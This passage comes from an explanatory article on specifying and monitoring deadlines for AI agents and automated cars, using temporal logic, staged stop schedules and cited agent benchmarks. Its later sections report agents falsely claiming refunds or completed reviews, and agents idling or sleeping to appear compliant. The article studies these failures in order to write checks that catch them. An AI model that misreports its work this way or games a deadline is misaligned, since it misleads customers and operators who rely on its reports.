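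An agent can also send progress reports while it is busy but no closer to finishing. The operator can ask for evidence, such as a falling number of records left to restore. This also removes the need to choose n. If the agent has 200 batches of records left and each report must show at least one fewer, there can be at most 200 reports, and the agent must finish within 201·d. With d = 5 seconds, that is about 17 minutes. A smaller migration automatically gets less time. The count should come from the database, not the agent, and the agent must not be able to add batches.

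### A guarantee for most sessions

Another approach tolerates some lapses. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard constraints, such as never revealing personal information, from soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone. An agent may break a soft constraint if it recovers within k steps. Bhardwaj calls this "bounded liveness" and argues that promising to recover without a time limit is in practice the same as not promising at all.

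The exact condition uses a score, C(t), the share of soft constraints that hold at step t, and an allowed shortfall δ. Whenever C(t) falls below 1 − δ, the score must be back at 1 − δ or higher by step t + k, or by the end of the session if that comes first. The agent must achieve this throughout a session with probability at least p. Apart from the cut-off at the end of the session, Bhardwaj writes the condition as

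P≥p [G(C < 1 − δ → F≤k C ≥ 1 − δ)]

The part in square brackets is an ordinary bounded response requirement, so a monitor can tell whether the agent missed the recovery window in a given session. But one missed window doesn't refute the whole guarantee, because with p = 0.95 an agent that satisfies it may still miss the window in one session out of 20. Even ten misses in a row would be very strong evidence of a violation rather than proof, because an agent that satisfies the guarantee has a tiny chance of producing them.

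Testing such a guarantee therefore takes many sessions. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), telling a 95% success rate from an 85% one with a 5% chance of error takes about 58 sessions if testers reassess the evidence after every session, and 184 if they fix the sample size in advance. The paper warns that neither result is valid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good.

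To show the value of recovery, Bhardwaj takes an agent with a 99% chance of complying at each step. Its chance of complying at all 100 steps of a session is 36.6%. If it recovers in time from 95% of its lapses, its chance of repairing every lapse in time is at least 95%. But the second figure is for a weaker standard, because the operator has agreed to overlook lapses that end in time. The agent still lapses as often as before. In Bhardwaj's tests of seven models, recovery rates ranged from 17% to 100%. At 17%, the agent in the example would have about a 43% chance of repairing every lapse in time, assuming independent lapses.

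The score has its own weakness because it averages over constraints. With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, an agent that breaks the same constraint at every step always scores 0.9. That score isn't below the threshold, so the agent never has to recover. If the constraint is about confirming refunds, customers may never hear anything, so refund confirmations need their own deadline. Obeying a stop instruction shouldn't be a soft constraint, because p = 0.95 would allow the agent to ignore the instruction in one session out of 20.

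### Warn, escalate, stop

If Bhardwaj's monitor has no automatic recovery for a lapse, it hands the problem to a person or a coordinating program. An operator can schedule this kind of handover with several deadlines for the same request. Let missed(d) be the event that d has just passed since a stop instruction and the agent hasn't halted:

G(missed(5s) → F≤1s warn agent)

G(missed(30s) → F≤1s alert operator)

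G(missed(120s) → F≤1s terminate agent)

These requirements apply to the supervising software. If the software meets them, the agent stops within 121 seconds whether or not it cooperates, and a slow but harmless halt triggers only a warning.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a staged response from cars that keep to their lane without help from the driver. When the system reaches a situation it must hand over, such as a motorway exit, it asks the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which may include stopping. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent an imminent collision, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre.

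Drivers have ten seconds to take over from an automated vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested this limit in driving simulators with 97 people, who didn't know about the limit and had up to 30 seconds to respond. Some took longer than ten seconds. Responses were slower and more variable at roadworks than when a traffic jam cleared. Earlier studies had found times from 3 to 20 seconds. The report questions whether ten seconds is enough.

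Some drivers met the deadline without being ready to drive. People who had been using a phone tended to take over quickly, but often kept using it while driving. Giving drivers more time might not solve this. TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a review of earlier research, cites evidence that drivers use all the time available, sometimes to finish what they were doing.

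With staged deadlines, the last stage has to be safe at whatever point the agent has reached in its task. Terminating the agent after 120 seconds could leave a migration half finished, so in that case the last stage should also restore a backup. A payment that goes out in 0.3 seconds is too fast for any schedule of warnings, and only a block on the payment tool can stop it.

### Three seconds after a cut-in

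Regulation No. 157 also covers what happens when another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap. In Lexploria's copy of the text, the car must restore its minimum following distance "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. A monitor can't check this requirement without a definition of "opportunity".

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used a number instead. They translated German motorway rules into metric temporal logic so that software could check recorded driving, drawing on legislation, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Their rule gives the car a time t_c, counted from the start of the cut-in, to restore a safe distance. With O for "once within the last", a simplified version is

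G(vehicle ahead ∧ ¬O≤t_c cut-in starts → safe distance)

In other words, the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last t_c seconds. This is stricter in one way than G(cut-in starts → F≤t_c safe distance), which a car could satisfy by restoring the distance for a moment and then getting too close again. The software applies the rule to each vehicle separately, so one cut-in doesn't excuse driving too close to another vehicle. But it doesn't check who caused the small gap, so a car that speeds up towards a vehicle that has just cut in doesn't break the distance rule until t_c has passed.

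Maierhofer and colleagues set t_c to 3.0 seconds. They list it among the "user-defined parameters" and give no reason for the value. They found that 62.92% of the more than 2,500 recorded vehicles complied at this setting, and they report no results for other values.

The safe distance has a much clearer justification. It is the gap that lets the car stop in time if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

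safe distance = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v·r

Here v and u are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and b are their strongest braking rates, and r is the car's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues chose a = 10 m/s², b = 10.5 m/s² and r = 0.3 seconds. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking a language model's driving decisions, uses the same formula.

The formula can show what a three-second deadline requires of the car. The table gives two cut-ins, assuming the car brakes steadily from the start and the other vehicle holds its speed.

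| | Vehicle at the same speed | Slower vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other vehicle | 30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Gap at the cut-in | 5 m | 20 m |
| Safe distance at the cut-in | 11 m | 31 m |
| Braking needed to comply in 3 seconds | 0.4 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |

In the first case, the car hardly has to brake. In the second, it must brake harder than 2 m/s², which Maierhofer and colleagues treat as abrupt. If it had five seconds, braking at about 1.9 m/s² would be enough. A car that measures the gap and both speeds could use a comfortable braking rate to calculate a deadline for each cut-in.

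## How do AI agents behave when they are given time limits?

A language model has no built-in clock, so it has to infer the time from its context, for example from timestamps in tool output, or call a tool that reads a clock. An agent that misjudges the time may miss a deadline it could easily have met.

### Working for a set time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how well agents control their running time on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Each agent did every task three times and was asked to work for a different duration each time, usually four times the previous one (for example, 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes). The requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The benchmarks' own time limits didn't apply, and the timer ran outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, so the agent couldn't alter it.

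In the table, a run is on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the requested time. The typical deviation is an average of the factor by which runs missed the requested time, so a run that lasts twice as long as requested and one that lasts half as long both count as 2.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times |
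| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. When given 16 times more time for the same task, Fable ran 1.9 times longer, Sol 5.0 times longer, and Astra 12.1 times longer.

Fable and Astra used different harnesses, which could have caused the difference, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks. Fable's typical deviation was 3.14 times in Claude Code and 2.99 in Codex. Astra's was 1.10 in Codex and 1.34 in Claude Code. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model. (The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of Astra's change.)

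These results are only indirect evidence about deadlines, because the agents were told to work "for a full" period, not to finish by a set time. An agent that finishes in ten minutes when asked to work for an hour has broken that instruction, but it would have met a one-hour deadline. Only the overruns are directly relevant to deadlines, and the small ones are weak evidence, since an agent trying to fill five minutes will naturally end slightly after five. Astra's overruns were mostly small, but Fable's were more serious. On the shortest request for each task, Fable overran 79% of the time, at a median of 1.8 times the requested duration.

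The ranking changes if every request is treated as a deadline with 5% grace. Astra would have met 66% of the deadlines, Fable 59% and Sol 52%. But the agents might have worked differently if they had been told to finish in time, so these figures don't predict how they would do under real deadlines.

Some of Fable's overruns happened because it thought first and checked the clock later. In one Codex run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, started counting from then, and answered after 15 minutes. A reminder after 60 seconds wouldn't have helped unless the harness could interrupt the model's reasoning.

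An operator might instead ask the agent how long it needs and use the answer as the deadline. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared such forecasts with how long the agents took in separate runs that had no requested duration. The forecast was too long for 83% of Sol's tasks, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's, so a deadline set this way would have been too short for up to 17%, 34% and 37% of their tasks, respectively. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though Astra keeps to a requested time well.

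### Where agents get the time from

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long their finished runs had taken, using 23 tasks. With the session record intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without those questions, the three agents' estimates were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The version without time cues also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, which may have contributed to the error. Still, these agents seem to judge elapsed time mostly from the session record, so a harness that strips timestamps to save tokens could make them worse at keeping deadlines.

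Supplying timestamps isn't enough, though. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which a user returns to something the agent has already looked up. The agent should look up a share price again after an hour, for example, but can reuse its earlier answer about a published regulation. Human annotators chose the better action in each case, and guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them.

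The models often ignored the timestamps. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning records contained one. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect, but further training on similar conversations greatly improved several small open models.

The models in that test are older than Fable and Astra, but the tasks also differ. When somebody asks an agent for the elapsed time, it will search its log for clues. In the conversations, nobody mentioned time, and the agent had to notice for itself that it mattered. An agent that is told its deadline only once, at the start of a long session, may also have to notice this for itself.

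### Seconds are harder than turns

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. Agents using a chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the total time only at the start, and in 32% when every message also showed the seconds remaining.

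The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine turns. It could evidently bargain well enough, but it had trouble with a limit in seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because turns vary in length.

How the agents learned about the time mattered a great deal:

- A repeated note that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, worked better than the countdown.
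- Repeating the original total raised GPT-5.1's rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%, while a countdown tested at the same time raised it to 23.0%.
- An instruction to keep track of the time raised GPT-5.1's rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, but it lowered GPT-5-mini's from 16.3% to 14.3%.

Operators who remind an agent of its deadline should test the wording on the model they use. Countdowns can also help when the limit is on tool calls. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), customer-service agents limited to 10 tool calls succeeded 47.8% of the time, and 55.5% when they could see how many calls they had left.

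*Timely Machine* describes a test in which models had to solve problems in 75% of the time they normally took, with a timer they could call. GPT-5.1 finished in time on 33% of problems from a hard mathematics competition, 48% of graduate-level science questions and 34% of problems from an easier mathematics set. It called the timer on only 8% of the science questions and easier mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the timer on every problem but finished in time on 33%, 43% and 75% of the three sets, respectively.

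Training helped more, raising Qwen3-8B's on-time rates on the three sets from 30%, 36% and 48% to 53%, 52% and 56%. The training gave no reward for a late answer and a larger reward for a correct one that used more of the available time. Rewarding longer use of the time may suit hard mathematics problems, but it would be wrong for a refund agent, because the customer gains nothing from having a confirmation delayed until just before the deadline.

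### Knowing that a deadline is out of reach

An agent that sees it will miss a deadline can warn the operator early. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability with five models in four environments, including software repair and warehouse management. They recorded each run without a budget limit. Then they replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more budget it would need, or to say if success was impossible. The budget was usually in tokens or turns, but the warehouse had limits on money, time and space.

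In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" warning saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This rule stopped only 37% to 58% of the runs that would fail, so an operator can't assume that an agent is on schedule because it hasn't given a warning.

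### Meeting a deadline in form only

A high on-time rate can hide poor responses. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept simulated laboratory samples. If its answer came late, the system rejected the sample. With a 2.1-second deadline, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the ones that arrived on time, because the model tended to reason longest where its answer made the most difference. An operator who looked only at the on-time rate and the average quality of all answers would have expected about twice the benefit the model delivered.

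Haiku attempted to answer the question, but agents can also meet a deadline with a response that fits the wording of the requirement without serving its purpose.

Agents sometimes give empty confirmations, saying they have completed a task when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight families of models. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the airline conversations where they failed and 47% of the retail ones, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two settings.

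Agents also sometimes say they are done before they have finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *RUIBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that control robots. Of the failed attempts, 82.1% with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex ended with a claim that the task was complete, usually without the agent checking the scene again. The rate was much lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), which also involves robots, at 15% to 34%.

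An agent can also spend its remaining time waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found that in 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up or had passed. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Fable had the answer to one science question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. By sleeping or checking the clock, these agents met a request to work for a full period without doing more work. Under a deadline, an agent could similarly have the confirmation ready but send it at the last moment. F≤d allows that, so an operator who wants the message sooner has to set a shorter deadline.

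### Writing a condition that a hollow response fails

The bounded refund requirement, G(refund → F≤d confirm), misses the airline agent's false claim altogether. The agent never issued a refund, so the trigger never occurred. The operator should start the clock at an event the agent can't skip, such as the company's approval of refund n for amount a:

G(approved(n, a) → F≤d (sent(n, a) ∧ O paid(n, a)))

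sent(n, a) means the email tool has delivered a message containing the refund number and the amount, and paid(n, a) means the bank's record shows the payment. O means "once", now without a time limit, so the payment must have happened by the time the email is delivered. A message that reads only "All done!" fails the first condition, and a confirmation of a payment that never happened fails the second.

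This is still a safety property if the clock keeps advancing, because each condition in the response depends only on the log up to that entry.

Checking only the agent's own report would also cause false alarms. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model reached the goal in 399 runs but did not report this in 201 of them. If only the payment matters, the operator can leave out sent(n, a).

Some hollow responses become visible only later. An agent that halts for a single step and then carries on satisfies G(stop → F≤3 halted). To rule this out, let p W q mean that p holds until q occurs, or forever if q never does. The requirement becomes

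G(stop → F≤3 (halted W resume))

where "resume" is an instruction from the operator. If the agent is working at any point after the third step and the operator hasn't told it to resume, nothing later can repair the violation, so this too is a safety property. But the monitor can no longer close the case when the agent halts. It has to keep watching until the operator sends "resume".

A condition about the future that has no deadline of its own can undo the benefit of the requirement's deadline. Suppose the operator lets the agent send the email before the payment and writes F≤d (sent ∧ F paid). Once the agent has sent the email on time, no finite log can show a violation, because the payment could still happen later. Giving the payment its own deadline, as in F≤d (sent ∧ F≤e paid), makes the requirement checkable again, but the verdict may take as long as d + e.

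Each stricter condition also requires more of the log or of whoever checks the response:

| The response counts only if | It rules out | The check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The email tool reports delivery | A claim with no message behind it | The tool's result |
| The message has the refund number and amount | An empty message | A fixed format |
| The bank's record shows the payment | A confirmation of a refund that never happened | Access to the bank's record |
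| The agent opened every required source | Some early reports of "done" | A complete log of file access |
| A reviewer approves the report | A thin report that cites every source | A reliable reviewer with enough time |

The requirement in the last row changes what the deadline guarantees. "A reviewer approves the report within two hours" is a safety property, but a monitor can check only whether the approval came in time, not whether the report was good. The review also counts toward the two hours, so if it takes 20 minutes, the agent has to deliver the report within an hour and 40 minutes.

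Using a second language model as the reviewer is cheap but may not be reliable. Advani tried five models with several prompts on the customer-service conversations. Given a genuine success and a false one, even the best combination of model and prompt would identify the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers tended to judge conversations with confident closing messages as successful. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks that were not in its training data, though agents trained to pass it might just learn different wording.

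Reviewers may judge an agent's work better from evidence of the result than from the agent's account of it. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model given the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

The person waiting for the result can also check it. In Advani's telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could independently verify what had happened, false claims made up only 3% of failures. This was only one setting, though, and it also differed from the others in other ways. An operator could require the customer to acknowledge the refund, but many customers never answer such messages, and each unanswered message would look like a missed deadline.
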